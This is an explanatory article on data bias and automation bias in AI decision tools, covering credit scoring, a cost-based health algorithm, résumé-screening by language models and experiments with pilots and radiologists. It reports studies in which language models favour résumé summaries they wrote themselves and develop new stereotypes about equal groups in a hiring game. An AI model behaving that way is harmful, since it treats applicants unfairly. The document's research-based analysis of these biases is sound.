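# Data bias and cognitive bias in AI decision tools, and how over-reliance erodes critical reflexes

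## Two sources of error in a decision made with an AI tool

A decision tool is software that gives a person a recommendation, score, alert or answer, while the person makes the final decision. Most current tools use machine learning, in which developers train a program on past examples until it can predict the answer for new ones. A decision made with such a tool can go wrong in two ways. The tool's output may be systematically wrong because of how people collected, labelled or measured its training data, a problem called data bias. Or the person may accept a wrong output that they should have questioned, often because of automation bias, the tendency to let a tool's output, or the absence of an alert, replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. People who rely on a tool for years may also stop questioning it or lose the skill to tell when it is wrong.

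The division of labour differs from tool to tool. Imaging software flags possible tumours on a scan. The radiologist decides whether the patient needs further tests, and remains responsible for the unflagged parts of the image. A recruitment program ranks 300 applicants, and the recruiter chooses whom to interview. A recruiter who opens only the top 20 files has in effect left the other 280 rejections to the ranking. A chatbot answers a tenant's question about withholding rent. The tenant decides what to do, usually without anyone else checking the answer or any record of how often such answers are right. In *Human supervision and decision-support systems*, a literature review for the French data protection authority, Barot (2024) writes that chatbots should at most advise on important choices such as buying a property, and never make the final decision.

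An AI tool meant only to advise can in practice make the decision if its users routinely follow its advice. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's credit assessment. The decision is only partly automatic, but the employee may lack the time, context or skill to do more than rubber-stamp the assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union dealt with this situation in December 2023, in a case about the credit scores that the German company SCHUFA supplies to banks. Bank employees formally made the lending decisions, but according to Barot, they followed the score so systematically that the court treated the score itself as a fully automated decision.

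### From past records to a final decision

A loan decision also shows where each kind of bias can enter. The bank begins with records of past borrowers' incomes, jobs and debts, and whether they repaid. Data bias can enter here, for example if the records leave out some kinds of applicant or reflect the prejudices of earlier loan officers. Developers then train a model on the records, which means adjusting it until its predictions fit them closely. *Bias in AI systems and AI aided decision making* (2021), a report from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, describes the knowledge inside such a system as statistical correlations in its training data. The records are the model's only source of information, so it learns a skew in them along with the other correlations. Choices about which algorithm to use, or which facts about a borrower to include, can also introduce errors, which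 the report lists separately from data bias.

When a new application arrives, the tool produces an output, such as a 30% risk of default with a red warning beside it. Any bias from the records is now part of that number, but the screen doesn't show it. The clerk's own cognitive biases then affect how the clerk interprets the output. The clerk may treat the warning as conclusive and leave the payslips unopened, or open them and notice only what fits the warning. If the clerk refuses someone who would have repaid, the error began in the tool's output and the clerk failed to catch it. The refusal also affects the bank's future records, because a person who never got a loan has no repayment history for the next round of training.

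People's cognitive biases can affect a tool long before the clerk uses it. Emory and Grossman (2026), in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice*, give an example from litigation, where lawyers label documents as relevant or irrelevant to train a program. Junior lawyers who receive a batch with almost nothing relevant in it tend to mark some documents as relevant anyway, because finding none feels like failing at the job. When the program trains on those labels, the lawyers' cognitive bias becomes data bias. Data bias can also arise without cognitive bias, as in ISO/IEC's example of a faulty sensor that feeds bad readings into the training data. Since human judgement may lie behind either kind of error, it is more useful to distinguish them by where a remedy has to act. Data bias has to be corrected in the records, the labels and the model, while automation bias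 requires a change in how people get from the tool's output to a final decision.

### Three meanings of "bias"

The word "bias" causes a good deal of confusion. In *Navigating the muddy waters of bias in artificial intelligence research*, Jarrahi, Karami and colleagues (2026) sorted the abstracts of 6,520 articles with software that groups texts by their vocabulary. They found that AI researchers use "bias" in different and sometimes incompatible ways. Some treat it as a setting to tune, without implying a fault. Three meanings matter for decisions made with a tool: systematic statistical error, unfair treatment of a group, and a tendency in human thinking.

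Statistical bias is the gap between what a procedure gives on average and the truth. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* (2022) gives the standard definition, which in symbols is

bias = E[θ̂] − θ,

where θ is the true value, θ̂ is the estimate, and E stands for the average over many repetitions. Software that measures tumours and comes out 2 millimetres too small on average has a bias of −2 millimetres, even if some single measurements are too large. Harm is no part of the definition. ISO/IEC offer the case of a self-driving car whose software regularly mistakes mailboxes for fire hydrants. The error is systematic, and it makes no difference as long as the car avoids both equally well.

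When most people call a hiring program biased, they mean that it treats people unfairly. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues, 2022), a report for the US standards agency NIST, describes two forms of unfair treatment that American courts recognise. Disparate treatment means treating someone less favourably because of a protected trait such as race or sex. Disparate impact means that a policy that appears neutral disproportionately harms a group with such a trait. Under the federal hiring guidelines quoted in the report, a group's selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate generally counts as evidence of disparate impact. If 50% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants pass a screening tool, the ratio is 0.7, which is below the four-fifths threshold of 0.8.

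Statistical error and unfairness overlap but are not the same. Emory and Grossman hold that all discriminatory bias is statistical bias, while some statistical bias discriminates against nobody. The mailbox example supports the claim about harmless error. The claim that all discriminatory bias is statistical is weaker, because it depends on what one takes as the truth. A tool trained on a prejudiced employer's past choices may predict those choices perfectly. It then has no statistical error when measured against the employer's records, but it does when measured against who would have done the job well. ISO/IEC avoid this problem by defining bias as any systematic difference in treatment and keeping "unfairness" as a separate term. Under that definition, a university that favours qualified applicants is biased, though it may be fair. Rejecting every applicant would be unbiased but unfair.

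Cognitive bias is a systematic tendency in human judgement to depart from a stated standard of good reasoning. The standard must be stated because a different one can change the verdict. *Causal foundations of bias, disparity and fairness* gives the example of people who avoid risk. Their behaviour may be biased by the standard of one model of rational choice, but perhaps not by that of prospect theory, a rival account of how people weigh gains and losses. A biased habit is not necessarily foolish, because many cognitive biases come from mental shortcuts that save effort and usually work. Trusting a reliable tool can be one such shortcut. Waters and Honenberger (2024), in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, recommend that anyone who calls a system biased name the standard it violates and explain whether the violation is undesirable, and the same advice applies to calling its users biased.

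Random error, such as a typing mistake in an income field or a lapse caused by a moment's distraction, has no consistent direction. Schwartz and colleagues distinguish it from bias because it may distort any one result but balances out on average, whereas bias distorts results systematically. Emory and Grossman apply the point to training data, where scattered mistakes tend to cancel out, while readings from a badly calibrated sensor are all wrong in the same direction and skew the model. More data therefore helps against random error, but more data from the same bad sensor only makes the wrong answer look more certain. Even when random errors balance out on average, they still cause wrong decisions in individual cases, as when an applicant loses a loan to a typing mistake.

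### Counting the errors in 100 cases

A tool that answers a yes-or-no question can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is a "yes" when the truth is "no", as when the tool flags a healthy patient's scan. A false negative is a "no" when the truth is "yes", as when it misses a tumour. Suppose a hospital runs its tool on 100 patients, and later tests and follow-up show that 20 of them have cancer. The tool misses 8 of those 20, a false negative rate of 40%, and flags 12 of the 80 healthy patients, a false positive rate of 15%.

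A radiologist can examine and dismiss a false positive because the tool marks it on the screen, but a false negative leaves no mark to examine. The distinction also matters for fairness, because a tool can be wrong equally often for men and women and still miss cancers mainly in women.

Altogether the tool is wrong in 20 cases of 100. The radiologist then decides in each case whether to order further tests, and that decision too can be right or wrong. Crossing the tool's result with the final decision gives four outcomes, here with invented numbers:

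| | Final decision right | Final decision wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tool right** | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| **Tool wrong** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| **Total** | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Three shares describe the whole table:

- **e** is the share of cases the tool gets wrong: 20 of 100, or 0.2.
- **f** is the share of those in which the final decision is wrong too: 10 of 20, or 0.5.
- **r** is the share of the tool's correct cases in which the final decision is wrong: 8 of 80, or 0.1.

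The share of wrong final decisions follows from them:

e × f + (1 − e) × r = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.18.

The tool alone would have made 20 mistakes. The radiologist corrected 10 of them but wrongly overrode the tool in 8 other cases, so together they made 18.

These shares count outcomes and don't by themselves show causes. The share e includes random errors as well as systematic ones, so a high e does not by itself show data bias. The share f has a similar limit. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviews how researchers measure people's use of AI advice. The oldest approach counts every case in which the tool and the person are both wrong as over-reliance, and every case in which the person rejects correct advice as under-reliance. But a radiologist who studied the scan and would have reached the tool's wrong conclusion alone falls in the same cell as one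 who never looked at the scan. To tell them apart, a researcher needs to know what each one thought before seeing the tool's output. The table also works only for yes-or-no decisions. On a question with several possible answers, a tenant can make a mistake without deferring to a chatbot, by rejecting its wrong answer and choosing a different wrong one.

### Why each source needs its own remedy

Suppose the hospital's supplier cleans up the training data and halves the tool's errors, so that e falls to 0.1, while the radiologists carry on as before. The tool is now wrong in 10 of 100 cases, and the radiologists miss 5 of those errors. They also wrongly overrule it in 9 of the 90 cases it gets right. Wrong decisions fall from 18 to 14, which benefits patients, but the radiologists still miss half of the tool's errors. The tool alone would now make only 10 mistakes, so their interventions do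 more harm than good.

If the data stay the same but the radiologists become better at catching errors, so that f falls to 0.25 while r stays at 0.1, they make 13 wrong decisions. The tool is still wrong 20 times in 100, so the next hospital to install it starts with the same error rate.

The EU's AI Act addresses both sources of error for tools in areas it classes as high-risk. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) lists data governance among the Act's requirements, alongside human oversight. The article on human oversight is aimed in particular at risks that remain after a supplier has met the other requirements. Its current wording, in the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires suppliers to enable the people who oversee a tool to disregard or override its output and to remain aware of automation bias, especially where the tool makes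 recommendations for human decisions.

Awareness of bias may be a weak defence against it. Schwartz and colleagues warn that human biases are mostly implicit, so "simply increasing awareness of bias does not ensure control over it". The oversight duties in Article 14 have also yet to take effect. According to the site AI Act Documents, they apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to products under Annex I, such as medical devices.

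## Data bias and how it enters a tool

Data bias is systematic error that a tool takes from its training data, and an error has to be an error about something. The definition is therefore incomplete until one names the target, meaning the quantity that the decision depends on. For a lender, the target might be an applicant's true risk of default. If Y is the target and S is the tool's estimate of it, the bias for a group g is

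bias(g) = E[S − Y | g],

which is statistical bias measured within one group. A credit tool that overestimates everyone's risk by five percentage points is biased, though it ranks applicants in the right order. If it overestimates risk only for the self-employed, some of them will lose loans to people who are less likely to repay.

*A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) argues that the term "biased data" is too broad to show how to fix a problem. In its example, an engineer builds a smile detector that misses women's smiles more often than men's. She adds photographs of women until they make up half the collection, and the detector improves. Her colleague tries the same fix on a program that predicts job candidates' suitability and marks women down. He adds more records of women, but nothing changes. The detector's training data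 had included too few women, whereas the hiring program had been trained on ratings in which people had already marked women down.

Three of the six sources of harm in their taxonomy concern data: historical bias, representation bias and measurement bias. Measurement bias covers both inaccurate measurements and accurate measurements of the wrong thing. Separating the two is useful because a better instrument fixes only the inaccurate measurements.

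### Four routes into the data

A sample is misleading when it contains too few examples of some of the people or things the tool will be used on. About 45% of the photographs in ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million labelled images, came from the United States, 1% from China and 2.1% from India. Suresh and Guttag cite tests in which software trained on ImageNet recognised bridegrooms less well in pictures from Pakistan or India than in Western ones. Proportional sampling doesn't always help. If a group makes up 5% of the population, a proportional sample of 1,000 people contains about 50 of its members, which may be too few to learn from. The developers' tests can have the same gap. In one standard set of test photographs for face-analysis software, dark-skinned women made up 4.4% of the faces. A program that failed on half of them and got everyone else right would still have scored 97.8%.

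Records of past unfair decisions bias a model even when the dataset is large. If a company rarely promoted women, a model that closely fits its promotion records will rarely recommend them. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (2024) calls this historical bias, the result of practices that favoured some social groups and shut out others.

Faulty measurement matters most when the fault differs between groups. Suresh and Guttag give the example of a factory that monitors one group of workers more strictly than another. Suppose both groups make 10 mistakes per 100 shifts, but inspectors check every shift in the first group and only half in the second. They will record 10 mistakes for the first group and 5 for the second, and a model trained on those records will rate the first group as twice as careless. Managers may then watch that group even more closely. Medical records can mislead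 in the same way. Doctors miss conditions involving self-reported pain more often in women than in men, so diagnosis records undercount the women who have those conditions.

Even accurate data may measure the wrong thing. The outcome developers care about often isn't recorded, so they train the model to predict a recorded one instead, called a proxy label. Police forces, for example, have data on arrests but not on all crimes. The same offence is more likely to lead to an arrest where officers patrol more heavily, so arrests overstate crime there relative to other areas. Universities that want to predict which applicants will succeed may settle for predicting their grades. *Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* gives an example of unfair measurement from the Covid pandemic, when students could not sit proper exams and past school performance was used as a measure of their ability.

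### A tool that was right about cost and wrong about illness

A health-care tool widely used in the United States in the 2010s shows how much harm a reasonable-looking proxy can do. It identified patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complicated illnesses extra appointments and attention from dedicated nurses. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used its scores for 49,618 primary-care patients at a large academic hospital, of whom 6,079 identified as Black and 43,539 as White. The hospital automatically put forward patients with scores in the top 3% and asked doctors to consider the programme for others above the 55th percentile.

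The tool used one year's insurance claims to predict how much each patient's care would cost the next year. Its makers treated cost as a stand-in for need, since sicker people generally use more care. They left race out of the inputs, but that gives little protection when other facts carry the same information. Loftus and colleagues note that a person's address often predicts their race well, in a paper reprinted with the audit in Stoyanovich and Wood's *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*.

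As a forecast of cost, the tool was accurate for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 on average and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome whichever group they belong to:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White],

where R is the score and Y the outcome. With next year's cost as Y, the equation roughly held. With illness as Y, it failed. At the score that triggered automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and White patients 3.8.

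Both results arise because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Suppose two patients have four conditions each, and the White patient's care will cost $10,000 while the Black patient's will cost about $8,200. Even a tool that predicts both costs perfectly will rank the Black patient lower, though the two are equally ill. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the spending gap, including difficulty getting to appointments or taking time off work, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' differing perceptions of Black patients.

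To measure the effect on selection, the researchers simulated a series of swaps. Starting at the cut-off for automatic selection, they replaced healthier White patients above it with sicker Black patients below it, until the next pair were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The second figure does not show what a better tool would have achieved, because the simulation used patients' actual illnesses, which a tool has to predict, and never brought in a sicker White patient from below the cut-off.

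A separate experiment gives a better idea of what a new label can do. The researchers trained three models in the same way on the hospital's records, changing only the outcome that each one predicted, and compared the 3% of patients with the highest scores:

| Outcome the model predicted | Share of all costs in its top 3% | Share of active chronic conditions in its top 3% | Black share of its top 3% |
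|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model selected, but the selected patients accounted for about a quarter less of total spending. That matters to a hospital that runs the programme to save money.

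The manufacturer then repeated the audit on 3.7 million of its own patients. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. When the researchers replaced cost with an index that combined predicted cost and predicted health, keeping the same patients, inputs and training process, the excess fell by 84% to 7,758. Doctors had corrected far less of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who eventually joined the programme, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked patients at random within each band of scores. A doctor who sees one patient at a time has little chance of noticing a fault that shows up only in averages over thousands.

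### An accurate record of an unjust world

Most people would agree on the target in the hospital's case, because a programme for the sick should go to the sick. Suresh and Guttag describe a harder case. In 2018, women made up 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives. If an image search for "CEO" returns women in 5% of its pictures, it matches the real share, and better sampling or measurement would not change the result. They still call this historical bias, because the world as it is may conflict with the values people want a model to follow.

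If data bias means error about a target, the search results are unbiased when the target is who runs large companies today, but biased when it is who could run one. The dispute is over which target to choose, and more data cannot settle it. Suresh and Guttag leave that choice to the people the results affect, among others. The same problem arises in lending, where more is at stake. If employers discriminate against disabled workers, disabled borrowers may in fact default more often. A score that predicts this correctly has no data bias about default, yet it passes the employers' unfairness on to the borrowers. One can accept that the score is accurate and still object to the lender's use of it. Addressing that objection requires a different lending policy or a different labour market.

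Labels that are human judgements pose a different problem. Suppose 60% of both male and female employees are competent, but supervisors fail to recognise one competent woman in four. Their ratings then show 60% of men and 45% of women as competent, and a model trained on those ratings will learn the 15-point gap. Testing the model on more ratings by the same supervisors will not reveal the error, because the test data has the same fault as the training data. The supervisors' cognitive bias has become data bias, like that of the junior lawyers who marked irrelevant documents as relevant. It can also affect more people, because a supervisor misjudges only the people on one team, while the model can apply the same misjudgement to every applicant.

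Suresh and Guttag's formal account explains why more ratings won't help. They describe a dataset as the product of separate steps. Step s samples people from the population, step r records their real traits as features, and step t records their real outcomes as labels. Collecting more records of women changes s, but the supervisors' error is in t, so it affects old and new records alike.

Human judgement can be a good label when opinions are what the tool is meant to predict, such as which of two slogans customers prefer. It becomes a problem when it stands in for a fact that nobody has checked. Often the fact cannot be checked, as when an employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed.

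### Bias that the records do not contain

Good data can still produce a biased tool. Suresh and Guttag give the example of HbA1c, a blood measure that doctors use to diagnose and monitor diabetes. HbA1c levels differ in complex ways between ethnic groups and between men and women, so a model that uses them the same way for everyone may suit no group well, even if all groups are equally represented in the data. A later version of their taxonomy, which *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises, adds "learning bias" for modelling choices that widen gaps in performance.

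Language models, the technology behind chatbots, complicate matters further because developers train them in stages. In pre-training, a model learns to predict text from an enormous collection of writing. Post-training, or alignment, then uses curated examples and human preferences to make it follow instructions and respect social norms. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on 177 occupations. Each model chose between two résumés 70,800 times. The résumés stated the candidate's gender, race and disability status, which the researchers varied independently of qualifications. Aligned models picked women 13% more often than equally qualified men, Black candidates 8% more often than White ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than others.

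Wang and colleagues compared ten aligned models with their pre-trained versions to isolate the effect of alignment. Alignment increased the advantage of women by 396% and that of Black candidates by 413%, and worsened the penalty for disability by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting points were small. The figure for women implies a rise in advantage from under 3% to about 13%. Qualifications also had almost no effect on the pre-trained models' choices, so those choices were closer to random than to fair. Human employers did worse on race and disability. In a pooled analysis of earlier experiments with fictitious applications, Black applicants received 32% fewer positive replies than White ones, and disabled applicants 41% fewer than others.

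Alignment also uses data, and Wang and colleagues looked there for the cause of the disability penalty. Only one model family in their study, Olmo 3, has fully public training data. In the safety portion of its alignment examples, texts that argue for a group's equal standing were 34% rarer for disability than for gender and 40% rarer than for race. This fits the pattern in the hiring results, but it comes from one model family, and nobody has retrained the model on balanced examples to see whether the penalty disappears. If the explanation is right, the penalty is still a result of data bias, but an audit of the original web text would not uncover it.

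Other hiring studies agree only in part. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, compared ten models before and after post-training and found that post-training made them 3.6% less likely to call back older applicants. In the Olmo models, they traced the shift to the stage where developers train on example answers, which also improved selection on merit the most. They also cite Itzhak and colleagues (2025), who found that pre-training data has the largest influence on a model's biases and post-training a secondary one. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) found little or no average difference between groups when models had a clear job description to match against. It used 400 first names to signal ethnicity and gender, and the significant differences were mostly in one model, Nemotron. A name is a weaker cue than an explicit statement of race, which may explain some of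 the disagreement.

Models that screen résumés can also favor text they wrote themselves, whatever group the applicant belongs to. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) reports a test of this on 2,245 résumés that people wrote before language models were common. Several models each wrote a new opening summary for every résumé from the rest of its contents, then chose between their own summary and the human one for the same candidate. After controlling for the quality of the writing, the researchers found a self-preference of 67% to 82% in the major models. The figure is a difference between two probabilities, so 82% means that a model chose its own summary about 91 times in 100. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their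 own résumés.

The tests used models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, which are now about two years old, so the exact rates may have changed. Removing prejudiced hiring records from the training data would not obviously help, because the preference depends on who wrote the text. Xu and colleagues had more success changing how employers use the models. Telling the model to ignore a résumé's origin, or having it vote alongside smaller models that were worse at recognising their own writing, cut the preference for machine-written text by 17% to 63%.

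The clearest evidence that a model can form a new bias comes from Princeton and the University of Chicago. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, had models play a hiring game with four invented peoples, the Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. In each of 40 rounds a job came up, one member of each group applied, and the model learned whether its choice had succeeded. Every candidate had a 90% chance of success at every job, so the groups did not differ at all. The researchers sorted the jobs into four classes and measured how far each group became confined to some of them:

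SI = 2 − average H(p),

where p is the spread of one group's hires over the four classes, and H is its entropy, which is 2 for an even spread and 0 if all the hires fall in one class. The index therefore runs from 0 to 2. Random hiring scored 0.25, since a few hires per group never spread out perfectly. Human players scored 0.84, and the leading models of the time averaged 1.39.

A model hires a Tufa doctor, who succeeds, as nine in ten would. It then hires another Tufa for the next medical job, so it rarely gets evidence that a Weki would have done just as well. *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result From Locally Adaptive Exploration* (Bai, Fiske and Griffiths, 2022) had already explained human stereotypes about equal groups in this way. Which group ended up in which jobs changed from run to run, so the bias did not come from a fixed association with the names. Larger and newer models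 segregated the groups more. Asking the models to be fair helped only sometimes, but a bonus for hiring groups that had not yet held a type of job brought almost every model below the random score.

The game exaggerates the danger in one respect, because the candidates differed only in their group label. When Wu and colleagues asked models to assign refugees to cities and gave them each refugee's age and education, segregation fell sharply, though some remained in some models. *Your AI Bosses Are Still Prejudiced* (2025) also separates new stereotypes from inherited ones. Model-driven workers identified only by numbers began with nearly uniform associations between people and jobs, and stereotypes emerged later. When the researchers added names and physical descriptions, familiar social stereotypes appeared, although the descriptions contained no relevant qualifications.

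### Would cleaner data solve the problem?

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) accept that cleaner training data "remains valuable" but doubt that it will be enough to remedy bias. They argue that models exaggerate the biases in their data rather than only reflecting them, that models develop biases the data do not contain, and that many of these biases grow with each new generation of models.

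Amplification is the weakest of these grounds. A model can only exaggerate a skew that already exists, so removing the skew from the data should still help. The claim that newer models are more biased has mixed support. They segregated more in the hiring game, but Wu and colleagues acknowledge that they do better on standard tests that ask one question at a time. Marin-Llobet and colleagues reply that such tests miss covert bias. They cite models that describe African Americans favourably when asked directly but assign lower-status jobs to speakers of African American English. That is a good reason to distrust a favourable score on a simple test, but it doesn't show that bias is rising in general.

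The main problem with the cleaner-data argument is that models can form new biases from accurate data. In the hiring game, models received accurate feedback about equal groups and still segregated them. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found that even correct and clearly labelled information can bias a model. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 that two invented currencies had equal value, and that people preferred 12 units of one to 11 of the other. That choice reveals no liking for either currency, since 12 units are worth more than 11, but the models then favoured the one people had picked. In another test, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. The stronger the loss aversion in the summary, the more of it the models showed, even though the text described it as a bias. The researchers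 had told the models to answer only from the summary, which may have encouraged copying. Both tests put the information in the prompt, so they show how models use what they read and only suggest what happens in training.

How much cleaner data can reduce bias therefore depends on the tool. The hospital's software predicted a single recorded outcome, and choosing a better one removed most of its measured bias. A language model that ranks applicants has no single outcome to replace, and its preferences may come from web text, alignment examples or its own earlier choices. Testing the finished model on matched résumés can reveal a bias from any of these sources, but not which source it came from. To find the source, researchers need copies of the model from successive stages of training, which Marin-Llobet and colleagues want AI companies to provide.

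## Automation bias as a tendency of the user

Doctors seeing one patient at a time could hardly have noticed the bias in the cost-based tool. But people also follow computers when evidence that the computer is wrong is easy to find. Researchers first studied this in airline pilots, whose cockpits had automatic monitors and electronic checklists long before AI tools reached hospitals.

In 1992, Kathleen Mosier and two colleagues had pilots handle an engine fire in a flight simulator. An electronic checklist wrongly advised some of them to shut down the engine that was not on fire. As Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx recount in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (2026), 75% of these pilots followed the advice, although other cockpit indicators contradicted it. Among pilots with a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake.

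Mosier and the psychologist Linda Skitka introduced the concept of automation bias a few years later. In 1998 Mosier and colleagues defined it as the errors that result when people use automated cues as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A heuristic is a mental shortcut. People make commission errors when they act on a tool's wrong recommendation, and omission errors when they miss a problem because the tool did not flag it.

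Knowing the correct procedure may not prevent automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes a simulation in which researchers reminded pilots before the flight that five other indicators could confirm an engine fire. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down an engine. On a questionnaire afterwards, the pilots answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

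### The 1999 flight experiment

People miss things without automated aids too, so a missed warning is not by itself evidence of automation bias. To find out how many misses an aid adds, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) gave an automated monitoring aid to half of 80 students doing the same simulated flight task, in a study titled *Does automation bias decision-making?* Each student used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and several gauges. The researchers scored 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone.

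The aid announced events and recommended responses, but it failed to announce six events and gave a wrong instruction at six others. The researchers had told the students that it could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right.

Skitka's *Automation*, the project's final report to NASA, gives the fullest figures. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 (41%) of the six events it failed to announce, while students without it missed 0.18 (3%). Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 (65%) of its six wrong instructions. Almost a quarter of them followed all six, and only one student followed none.

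In the abstract of their article, Skitka and colleagues write that participants without the aid outperformed those who had it. That is true of the events the aid got wrong. Over all 100 events the aided students did better, with 88.67 correct responses on average against 83.68. The shares e, f and r from the hospital example show how the two results fit together:

- The aid was wrong in 12 of 100 events, so e = 0.12.
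- The students went wrong in 6.36 of those 12, so f = 0.53.
- They also went wrong in about 5 of the 88 events the aid got right, so r = 0.056.

Their error rate was therefore

0.12 × 0.53 + 0.88 × 0.056 = 0.113,

or about 11 errors in 100 events. Students without the aid made about 16. The aid spared its users some errors, but they contributed little of their own, since the aid's instructions alone would have been wrong 12 times. They caught between five and six of its mistakes and added five new ones.

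The students who obeyed instructions that the gauges contradicted may never have looked at the gauges, or they may have looked and believed the computer anyway. Jovchevski and colleagues use the term weak automation bias for following a tool without consulting the available evidence against it, and strong automation bias for following it despite being aware of that evidence.

Skitka tried to separate the two with a written scenario. Seventy students imagined that they were flying an aircraft and had just heard a loud bang and smelled smoke. The computer recommended turning off engine 1, but the gauges indicated that engine 2 was failing. The students made 18 choices, each time knowing how reliable the computer and the gauges were. They mostly followed whichever was more reliable and showed no overall preference for the computer.

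This suggests that the students in the flight task had failed to check, which is weak automation bias. It doesn't rule out the strong kind, because a student with both readings on the page has an easier job than a pilot in an emergency. Jovchevski and colleagues also mention Skitka's earlier finding that belief in computers' superior judgement strongly predicted obedience, even when contradicting information was easy to see.

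### Counting changes of mind

To separate deference from mistakes that people would have made anyway, researchers record a person's first judgement, then show the advice and record the final judgement. If a correct first judgement becomes wrong after wrong advice, the advice is the likely cause. The rate of automation bias is then

correct judgements that wrong advice overturned ÷ correct judgements that met wrong advice.

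Published rates of automation bias are hard to compare because they use different denominators. Suppose a doctor judges 200 scans and is right about 150 of them. The tool then gives wrong advice on 30 of those 150, and the doctor switches to the wrong answer 6 times. The rate is 20% if the 6 switches are divided by those 30 scans, but 3% if they are divided by all 200.

Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, used this approach with 28 pathology experts. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate. The AI improved their accuracy overall, but it also produced a 7% rate of automation bias, meaning correct first estimates that became wrong after wrong advice. Earlier medical studies had found rates of 6% to 11%. Time pressure did not make these reversals more frequent, but the resulting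 estimates were further from the truth.

A switch is only indirect evidence of how someone reasoned. Some of the pathologists might have changed their estimates after two weeks even without advice. A person may also weigh the advice carefully, find it persuasive and still be wrong. Both possibilities would make the measured rate of automation bias too high.

The method can also make the rate too low by preventing the shortcut it is meant to detect. People asked for a first judgement have to examine the case before they see the tool's output. Many real tools show their output straight away, and a busy user may never form an independent view.

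### Doctors who see the answer first

In the best-known medical experiment on automation bias, *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and assign each one a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category from the start and believed it came from an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first 10 images, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust them, and wrong for 12 of the next 40.

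| Experience of the radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. But experience may not help with every kind of error. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a study by Mosier and others in which experienced pilots were more prone to omission errors than inexperienced ones.

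The inexperienced readers' fall from 79.7% to 19.8% presumably reflects both the benefit of correct suggestions and the harm of wrong ones. If they would have rated 60% of the images correctly without help, correct suggestions raised their score by about 20 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 40. Comparing right with wrong suggestions does not measure their unaided score, so it cannot separate the two effects.

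These suggestions led mainly to commission errors. An eye-tracking study described in AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* provides evidence of omission errors. When the AI failed to mark a cancer, the median share of cancers that readers detected fell from 71% to 39%. Readers also spent less time looking at the cancers, a sign of reduced monitoring.

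Qazi and colleagues tested doctors who understood AI's weaknesses in a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do and how to evaluate their answers critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o and ordinary reference sources. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

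Three physicians who did not know which group each answer came from scored the diagnostic reasoning. Doctors given error-free recommendations averaged 84.9%, and those given recommendations with planted errors averaged 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The doctors' leading diagnosis was correct in 90.5% of cases in the first group and 76.1% in the second.

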